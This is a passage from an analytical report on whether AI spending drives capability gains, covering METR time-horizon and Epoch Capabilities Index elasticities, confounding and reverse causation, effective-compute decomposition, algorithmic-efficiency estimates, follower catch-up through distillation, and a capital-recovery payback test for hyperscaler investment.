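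The ECI is already roughly logarithmic, so comparing it with spending means dividing the points gained by the number of times spending doubled. Capex grows 1.7-fold a year, which is 0.77 doublings (log₂ 1.7), and compute spending grows 3.5-fold, which is 1.81 doublings (log₂ 3.5).

| Spending series | Growth factor per year | Elasticity of time horizon | ECI points per doubling of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
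| Hyperscaler capex | 1.7 | 4.3 | 18 |
| AI companies' compute spending | 3.5 | 1.8 | 8 |

An elasticity of 4.3 means the horizon grows about 20-fold for each doubling of capex (2^4.3), while an elasticity of 1.8 means it grows about 3.5-fold for each doubling of compute spending. The capex elasticity is higher only because capex grew more slowly, so the same progress in capability is spread over fewer doublings. Anyone who quotes "the return to AI spending" without naming the spending series could misstate the elasticity by a factor of more than two.

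The figure of 4.3 also combines a horizon trend reported in November 2026 with a capex trend that Epoch AI fitted to 2023–2025. Using the same period for both lowers the figure. From 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days, which is 6.9-fold growth a year, and capex grew 72 percent a year, which gives 3.6. For the latest year, using the 84 percent capex growth of the four largest companies gives 3.8.

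The choice of tasks matters about as much. When METR revised its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose. For the same models and budgets, the matched elasticity would have been 2.8 with the old suite instead of 3.6.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data and found that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An elasticity depends only on the doubling time, so these errors affect it less than they affect a claim that a model "can do 12-hour tasks". The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals did METR's harder tasks, a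 bias that remains untested.

The elasticity can be very different for a different ability. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning, their time horizon is only about three minutes and has doubled roughly every year since 2019. With capex growing 70 percent a year, the elasticity of this horizon would be 1.3.

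### Why these ratios are not effects

The ratios include all the progress that came from cheaper chips and better algorithms, as if spending had produced it. Some gains were also unusually easy to make. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, rather than to more research effort.

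Greater capability can also increase spending. Better models attract customers, and serving those customers takes more compute, so spending on inference is largely a result of capability. Hyperscalers' capex also rises when earlier models sell well. Spending on research and training alone would be a better series to compare with capability, but few companies report it separately from spending on serving customers.

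### Lags and unreleased models

Companies spend money on data centers well before they release the models trained there. Suppose a company pays for a building 21 months before a model's release and for the servers and other computing hardware nine months before. These delays are assumptions, and real ones vary widely. If the hardware makes up $30 billion of a $44 billion data center, the average dollar is spent about 13 months before the release. With capex growing 70 percent a year, spending was then about 57 percent of its level at release. Dividing a new model's score by the current year's capex would therefore greatly overstate the money behind it.

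Under steady growth, though, the lag doesn't affect the elasticity. Moving a straight line sideways doesn't change its slope, so ln 1.7 is the right divisor whether the delay is three months or three years. The lag matters when growth speeds up or slows down, which is also when the data are most informative. Rented compute has a shorter lag because it is billed around the time the machines run, while Meta's future leases in Louisiana and Texas have a very long one.

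Public scores also leave out unreleased models, although the spending series includes the cost of training them. If companies always wait about the same time before a release, the delay only lengthens the lag between spending and measured capability. If they start to hold models back for longer, progress in capability will seem to slow while spending continues.

Outsiders can rarely check which is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers some unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In the assessment's chart, the trend in capability scores rises 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and noticed that two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress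 at that rate. These small gaps are reassuring for those two models, but they don't show how far ahead a company's best internal model might be.

### Saturated tests and breaks in trend

A test can't measure how capable the best models are once they pass nearly everything in it. METR warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a larger factor than a year's growth at the latest rate.

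METR's November update added much longer tasks, which reduces the problem but means that time horizons from before and after the update come from different versions of the test. The safest way to handle this is to score several models on both versions and calculate growth within each. An analyst who simply added the new horizons to the end of the old series could mistake the effect of the new tasks for a change in the rate of progress.

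Real changes in the pace of progress are also hard to identify. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index), with progress two to three times faster on the reasoning line. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and training is easier.

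The date of the ECI's break depends on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to 15. The later one divides models by type and gives rates of 6 and 14. ECI points per doubling of capex would have roughly doubled at the break under the earlier analysis's rates and more than doubled under the later one's.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports another recent break, in which OpenAI's perplexity data departed from their trend but the ECI did not. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. METR hypothesizes that the two measures diverged because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Until someone tests this, a break in one measure is weak evidence that spending has become more or less productive.

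### Why any two rising series correlate

Suppose spending and horizons each grow at a constant rate. Then

ln C(t) = a + b·t and ln H(t) = c + d·t

and eliminating t gives

ln H = constant + (d ÷ b) · ln C

If spending rises by b each year and capability rises by d, plotting capability against spending gives a perfect straight line with a slope of d ÷ b, even if neither influences the other. A high correlation between spending and capability shows only that both grew steadily.

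Federal AI spending makes a good test case because federal agencies paid for hardly any of the frontier models METR tested. The AI Index's yearly obligations rose from $0.81 billion in 2019 to $5.85 billion in 2024. Their logarithm has a correlation of 0.98 with the calendar year, so it would correlate almost as closely with anything that grew at a steady rate. Comparing that growth with METR's 196-day doubling time gives an apparent elasticity of 3.3, nearly as high as the matched figure for capex. Since the method gives a high elasticity even for spending that can't have had much effect, its result for capex isn't good evidence of an effect.

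A stricter test uses changes in growth rates. If spending drives capability with a constant elasticity, horizons should grow faster when spending grows faster, and the ratio of the two growth rates should stay about the same from year to year. The table combines the spending figures with horizon doubling times. The doubling times for 2024 and part of 2025 come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the one for 2026 is METR's latest rate. OpenAI's first growth factor is its yearly average for 2022–2024, and its last uses planned spending.

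| Year | Horizon growth factor | OpenAI compute growth factor | Capex growth factor | Elasticity, OpenAI compute | Elasticity, capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.72 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.72 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 2026 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

The ratios vary widely. Horizon growth sped up every year, while capex growth barely changed and OpenAI's compute spending grew more slowly than before. Three rows from different task suites are weak evidence, but they count against the view that a given percentage of extra spending buys a fixed percentage of extra capability.

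Spending may still affect capability after a delay. Hyperscaler capex grew by roughly 24 percent a year between 2019 and early 2023, and then by about 72 percent a year. Growth in the ECI sped up in September 2024, some 16 months after the change in capex, which is a believable lag. But an analyst who chooses the lag after seeing the data can line up any two series that each have one break. Analysts should instead estimate the lag from construction and training records before looking at the capability data.

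Comparing companies over the same period avoids some of these problems, because rivals share many of the same advances in chips and methods. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 28 points and OpenAI's by 19. Anthropic's spending went through about 0.6 more doublings than OpenAI's, so its extra 9 points work out to about 15 points per doubling. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025. If the comparison starts at the end of that month, the gains are 21 and 19 points, and the estimate falls to about 3 points per doubling. Moving the start by two months changes the estimate fivefold, so two companies are too few for a reliable one.

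### How the metric changes the size of a gap

Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose budget triples each year with one whose budget stays flat. Both improve as chips get cheaper and methods get better, but under the paper's assumptions the second follows the same path at only 55 percent of the first's speed. The table applies the paper's formulas, which use METR's older seven-month doubling time, to two developers who start level with GPT-4.

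| Years after the start | Gap in time horizon (hours) | Gap in success on one-hour tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 22 |
| 4 | 10 | 33 |
| 6 | 118 | 19 |
| 10 | About 14,000 | 3 |

Both columns come from the same models and the same difference in spending. The richer developer's lead keeps growing on the first measure but peaks and then nearly disappears on the second. The figures are illustrations, and nobody can test a 14,000-hour horizon, but they show that whether a news story reports a widening or closing gap may depend on the metric it uses.

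The paper proves that any measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score, eventually shows a shrinking gap between two developers, because both approach the same limit. For a measure with no ceiling and well-behaved growth, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Time horizons grow much faster than that, and so does the ECI if it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, as research cited in the paper suggests. In that case, a developer on a flat budget would fall behind by about 6 ECI points a year at the current pace.

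Changing how a measure is expressed can also reverse the result. A rise from 98 to 99 percent on a benchmark looks tiny, but it halves the number of errors, and Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving errors takes roughly 90 times the training compute. The extra point matters little to someone who checks every answer, but it lets someone who runs a long chain of steps without supervision make the chain about twice as long.

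The right measure depends on what someone needs the model to do. Chess programs may still gain from more compute, but a cheap phone can already beat any human player, so extra spending no longer matters for beating people. Similarly, a public laboratory on a flat budget can expect to catch up with today's frontier within some years if it needs a model for a fixed job, such as sorting documents or checking for a known type of software flaw. The spending gap still matters if the laboratory has to test the newest private models on the longest tasks they can do.

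## Separating the effect of money from other causes of progress

Increased spending directly accounts for about a quarter of the recent growth in the effective computing power behind frontier models. The rest comes from cheaper compute, the rising share of compute that leading developers use, and algorithmic progress, though companies pay for much of that progress too. With methods held constant, doubling a model's training compute seems to add about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or roughly four months of progress at the recent pace.

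### Four factors

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new method lets a company train an equally good model with a third of the compute, its effective compute triples without a single new chip. For frontier developers,

effective compute = total spending × compute per dollar × frontier share × algorithmic efficiency

Since the four factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too, and the logarithms of those rates add. Each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the logarithm of the total growth rate.

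| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending (hyperscaler capex) | 1.7-fold | 23% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.5-fold | 17% |
| Frontier developers' share of compute | 1.3-fold | 12% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 48% |
| Effective compute | 10-fold | 100% |

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of these factors. If it only doubled each year, spending's share would rise to 28 percent, and if it grew tenfold a year, the share would fall to 15 percent.

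Tenfold annual growth in effective compute is roughly consistent with measured gains in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. At that slope, tenfold growth should add 6.5 × ln 10, or 15 points a year, close to the 14 points that Epoch AI measures. If algorithmic efficiency alone grew tenfold a year, with growth in physical compute on top of that, the predicted gain would be 23 points. The check is loose because the slope comes from the same line of research as the index, and using it assumes that better methods help small and large models equally.

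The frontier share in the table is based mostly on OpenAI, the only leading developer that has published its data center capacity over several years. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so its share grew about 1.3-fold (4 ÷ 3). But OpenAI also uses this compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that research and training used about half of it in 2025 and a larger part in 2024. If that part fell from two thirds to a half, OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.4-fold in 2025 while its total compute grew 4.5-fold, so the frontier share for research barely rose.

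Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives fivefold. That is twice as fast as chip sales have grown since 2024, which would mean that developers have been using a growing share of the world's chips for their largest training runs or making those runs longer. But few companies have disclosed training compute since early 2025, so the fivefold trend may not have lasted.

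### Compute per dollar

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Hyperscaler capex has grown about 1.7-fold a year. Dividing one by the other gives

2.5 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 1.5

so each dollar seems to buy about 1.5 times as much compute as it did a year earlier.

This result is rough because the two series differ in scope and timing. The chip series covers buyers worldwide, whereas the capex series covers five American companies. Capex also includes buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses. The capex trend runs from 2023 to 2025, while the chip trend starts in 2024 and continues into 2026. A company may also pay for a building a year or more before it buys the chips for it.

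Epoch AI avoids most of these problems by measuring performance per dollar directly, dividing the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. In nominal dollars it rose 45 percent a year, which is the right figure to compare with capex and almost matches the rough result.

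The match is partly luck, because neither chip spending nor chip performance grew steadily. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives the following yearly totals in 2025 dollars:

| Year | Spending on AI chips ($bn) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | | | |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

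In 2024, higher spending accounted for about 85 percent of the growth in compute sold, measured on a logarithmic scale. In 2025, its share fell to 43 percent because buyers switched to Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips. An average over both years hides this change, and a forecast that assumes chips improve steadily could be badly wrong for any single year.

Epoch AI's measure uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which is higher than real workloads get. It also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. Companies that rent chips can face a different trend. According to Epoch AI, the rental price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, even while new chips offered buyers more performance per dollar.

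### How fast methods improve

Researchers have mostly estimated algorithmic progress from records of past models. One approach is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this for hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. They estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The other approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that amount of compute fell. Scher (2025) used this approach, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, used both. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted another statistical model.

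A newsletter from Epoch AI collects these estimates:

| Study | Method | Efficiency growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Mainly a statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
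| Same paper, simpler regression | Statistical model | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Same paper, direct observation | Fixed capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (range of estimates) |
| Scher (2025) | Fixed capability | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |

The interval for the 2024 study comes from a later calculation with updated data and is wider than the original. The range of two to six that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites from that study now looks too narrow.

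Both approaches have serious weaknesses. Comparisons at a fixed capability often rest on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched its performance with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. Statistical models need assumptions about which developers had which methods. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the study's estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

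Most of these estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained model to reason and follow instructions. By one estimate in the newsletter's table, early reasoning models improved on some tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the newsletter, guesses that efficiency now grows about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times.

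Published figures can seem to agree more than they do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply similar halving times but have different bases: about eight months from a figure for training compute, about six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about seven and a half months from the cost of running models.

### Gains that depend on scale

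Experiments can help where the historical record is patchy. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and replaced older components with newer ones, one at a time, to measure how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved compute efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so combining results from papers on single improvements can greatly overstate progress.

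The team then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with compute. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 percent of that gain in logarithmic terms.

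Improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or around 9 percent a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is much lower than other measures of efficiency progress. Gundlach's later analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held model size and data fixed and found a rate of about 1.6-fold a year.

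Some of what looks like algorithmic progress results from spending more, so the factors in the table are not fully separate. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the total algorithmic gain is about 20-fold for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²², so it grows about 2.3-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If a company trained the same design with ten times the compute, its effective compute would therefore rise 23-fold, and an analyst would credit the extra factor of 2.3 to better algorithms even though nobody had invented anything.

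Measured efficiency gains also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models with the same modern design would appear to become about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Steady progress measured from a 2012 baseline therefore doesn't guarantee that companies are still finding better methods.

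However, the extrapolation extends the LSTM trend across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, and the largest LSTM in the experiments had only about 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The experiments also did not test changes in training data, and Ho suspects that better data explain most of the recent progress. Developers now filter their data heavily and use text written by other models. In the year before Ho's newsletter, capability kept rising without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

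### Progress that companies pay for

Better methods come from researchers and experiments, and both cost money. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other research, and about 10 percent went into the final training of its models. Staff account for about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to an older estimate. Headcount at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year.

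Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in its inputs, with each input weighted by its share of spending. Suppose staff make up a third of the cost and grow 2.5-fold a year, while experimental compute makes up the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Then

growth of research effort = ⅓ × ln 2.5 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10

which is a threefold increase a year. If efficiency also triples each year, every 1 percent of extra research effort has gone along with about 1 percent of extra efficiency. In their model, with AI's own contribution to research left out, efficiency gains slow down once research effort stops growing. So a freeze on budgets would slow algorithmic progress as well as purchases of chips.

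The share of growth that an analyst attributes to money depends on how much of the improvement in methods they credit to spending. If they count only capital expenditure, the share is 23 percent. Adding all algorithmic progress raises it to 71 percent, which is too high because developers also use methods published by universities and other companies. A single company can therefore get some progress for free that the industry as a whole had to pay for.

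The inputs to AI research are also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Older estimates of the cost of research effort will not include most of this growth.

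### Which way the influence runs

The best evidence that spending raises capability comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers keep the method constant and vary only the amount of compute. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors, and the improvement follows a regular curve. Investor sentiment can't explain this result, because the same people train every model at about the same time. But the experiments use models far smaller than frontier models, and they measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a stand-in for how well it does useful work.

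For larger models, researchers have to rely on comparisons. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression is

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. A model that scores 50 percent would reach about 69 percent with ten times the compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, which comes to 7.5-fold over the sample, or roughly 3.4-fold a year. The developer term captures lasting differences between companies.

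Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. Their equation's measure of performance rose by 2.5 from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and compute alone would have raised it by 2.9. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than expected from its release date and developer, which offset some of the gain from compute.

That result depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. The paper uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute explains at most 2.2 of the 2.5 improvement. The paper also finds a smaller coefficient among large models from major developers, 0.47 instead of 0.79. With both changes, compute explains about 1.3, or half of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues still found compute to be the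 main driver when they repeated the analysis without the uncertain estimates, so that conclusion looks sound even if the 80 to 90 percent figure doesn't. They left out reasoning models, which now lead the field.

There is also good evidence that capability attracts spending. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and quarterly spending on AI chips quadrupled during 2023, from $3.8 billion to $15.5 billion in Epoch AI's data. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. xAI had built the computers, but the compute went to Anthropic because demand for its models was growing faster.

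When spending and capability each affect the other, a simple regression of capability on spending overestimates the effect of spending. Suppose that 1 percent more spending raises capability by 0.2 percent, that 1 percent more capability raises spending by 0.5 percent, and that unexpected changes in the two are equally large. The regression would estimate the effect of spending at 0.56, nearly three times its true size. If the true effect were 1, the estimate would be 1.2, so the error is larger when spending has less effect.

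A similar problem arises when something else increases both spending and capability. Better chips make data centers more attractive to buy and the resulting models stronger. A discovery such as reasoning training immediately raises capability and gives companies a reason to buy more compute. Investor sentiment also matters because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, leading developers fund much of their work with outside investment made in expectation of later success. Optimism can attract talented staff as well as money, so a regression may include the staff's contribution in the estimated effect of money.

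A change in investor sentiment unrelated to AI would be a useful test of whether money affects progress. If a rise in interest rates cut every developer's budget and progress slowed a year or two later, it would be hard to argue that weaker models had caused the cuts. Funding has grown too steadily since 2023 to provide such a case.

### Large spenders and leading models

Comparing rivals at a single date holds constant the causes of progress they share. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of compute in use with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores.

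| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents, 90% interval) | Highest-scoring model, spring 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Muse Spark | 155 |

The two rankings agree perfectly, but that means little with four developers and overlapping intervals. They no longer agreed by June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, higher than any model in the table, even though Anthropic had started the year with about a third less compute than OpenAI.

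Some of the largest spenders have not had the best models. Amazon had the highest capex of any hyperscaler in 2025, but it rents much of its capacity to others. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but used many of them to choose which advertisements and posts to show users. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the value of compute. The compute available to a company's AI laboratory is a better basis for comparing firms than the parent company's capex.

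Grok 4 is a harder case, because xAI used the compute to train the model itself. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5 (other Epoch AI work puts the ratio at about five). Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, and Mertens and colleagues found that even models from the same company commonly differ in efficiency by a factor of 40. This one comparison therefore shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee a lead, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

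Comparisons between countries involve much larger differences in money. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. If capability rises 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. Private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's in 2025, or 4.5 doublings, so the lead is less than 2 points per doubling of investment. Using total investment since 2013, for which the ratio is less than six, gives about 3 points per doubling.

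Both figures are below the 4.5 points per doubling from research on training compute. Counting China's government guidance funds would narrow the gap in money and raise the estimates. Adjusting for chip quality would lower them, because a dollar often bought less computing power in China. In 2024, Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under American export rules, delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as its H100. That makes the gap in compute wider than the gap in money, and the short lag more surprising.

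### Followers, imitation and distillation

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by only about four months, or 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. The gap had widened slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months and 7 points.

The two measures of the gap don't quite match, since 8 points would take almost seven months at the trend rate. One reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152 when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro raised the frontier to 159.

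The lag between open-weight models and the frontier also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

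The followers look even more impressive when models are compared by training compute. Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than a quarter of what GPT-4 needed in 2023, and scored over 20 points higher than GPT-4. It also scored about the same as Grok 4 with around 1/86 of the compute. These comparisons could suggest that most of the leaders' spending is unnecessary.

Comparing followers with leaders can overstate gains in efficiency, because followers can use what the leaders paid for. They read published research, learn from released products which ideas work, and sometimes train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. The usual compute figures leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. If a leader spends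 $1 billion on a model and a follower spends $30 million to copy most of its abilities, the follower appears 33 times as efficient, but it couldn't have made its model without the leader's $1 billion.

Estimates of catch-up progress are high partly for this reason. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the least compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached, and finds that this amount halves every two months. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, while the best models used more and more compute.

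Distillation probably isn't the whole explanation. Ho notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find rapid progress. So far, neither Chinese nor open-weight developers have taken the lead on the ECI. This could be because they only imitate the leaders, which would let them come close but not pass them, or because they have too little compute. A better test would compare followers that trained on a leader's outputs with followers that didn't, but few developers disclose whether they did.

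Comparisons between firms show what one company gains by outspending its rivals, but they miss what the rivals gain by imitating it. A follower that doubled its budget might move up by a few points, but if all the leaders halved theirs, followers would have less to copy and progress could slow for everyone. The low estimates from the comparison with China are therefore likely to understate the effect of the industry's total spending. Trends over time overstate it because they also include improvements that had other causes.

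This spillover would shrink if developers kept more of their methods secret or stopped others from training on their models' answers. Fogelson and colleagues expect that followers would then catch up more slowly, but would still catch up in the long run on measures with a ceiling, as long as the field shared some of its progress.

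## Estimating what capability gains return to investors

If $100 billion of AI equipment lasts five years, it has to earn about $26 billion a year after other costs to give investors a 10 percent return. By that test, the AI equipment and buildings that hyperscalers are paying for in 2025 and 2026 need to bring in roughly $300 billion to $400 billion of revenue a year. The generative AI industry, which sells models that produce text, images and code, was taking in about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Its revenue could reach the required level within a year or two if it keeps growing quickly.

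This payback test needs few assumptions, but it doesn't involve capability. An analyst can also compare AI companies' revenue with what they pay for compute, or estimate how much revenue rises when models improve. The last method comes closest to measuring what capability is worth to investors, but it has the weakest data.

### The payback test

The test uses the capital recovery factor, which turns an up-front cost into a yearly one. If an asset costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return of r, the yearly charge is

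A = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For $100 billion at 10 percent over five years, this gives $10 billion ÷ (1 − 0.621), or $26.4 billion a year. Over three years, it gives $10 billion ÷ (1 − 0.751), or $40.2 billion a year.

The money has to come from what remains of revenue after all other costs, so

required revenue = A ÷ m

where m is the margin before the cost of the equipment. A published gross margin is usually the wrong number to use here, because it already subtracts compute and the analyst would charge for the equipment twice. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the right size. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $17.0 billion of revenue and about $7.5 billion of costs other than compute, which left around 55 percent. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, about two thirds would have been left.

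| Life of the equipment | Yearly charge on $100bn ($bn) | Revenue needed at a 50% margin ($bn) | At 60% ($bn) | At 75% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40.2 | 80 | 67 | 54 |
| 5 years | 26.4 | 53 | 44 | 35 |
| 7 years | 20.5 | 41 | 34 | 27 |

Applying the test to the whole buildout requires an estimate of the AI part of hyperscaler capex. This was over $300 billion in 2025 and will be roughly $600 billion in 2026 if the four largest companies meet their October guidance and about $140 billion of the total goes to their ordinary business. If the assets bought with the combined $900 billion last five years, the annual charge is about $240 billion, and the revenue required at a 60 percent margin is about $400 billion a year.

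That is too strict for the buildings, which outlast the chips. The one-gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's model costs $38 billion up front. Capital charges on that cost are about $7.6 billion a year, or 20 cents per dollar spent up front. At that rate, the required revenue falls to $300 billion.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that puts the industry's actual revenue at $175 billion, with double counting removed. The shortfall doesn't yet mean that the investment has failed, since much of the 2026 spending pays for sites that will open in 2027 or later. Some of the equipment also improves advertising and search, and the $175 billion doesn't include that income. But the estimate of required revenue leaves out equipment bought before 2025 and everything that smaller cloud companies own. The industry would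 also have to keep earning the required revenue for the full life of the equipment.

### How long chips last

Shortening the assumed life of AI chips from five years to three raises the required revenue by half, so investors argue a lot about how long the chips last. The largest cloud companies have generally assumed five or six years for their servers, but critics think AI chips lose most of their value in two or three.

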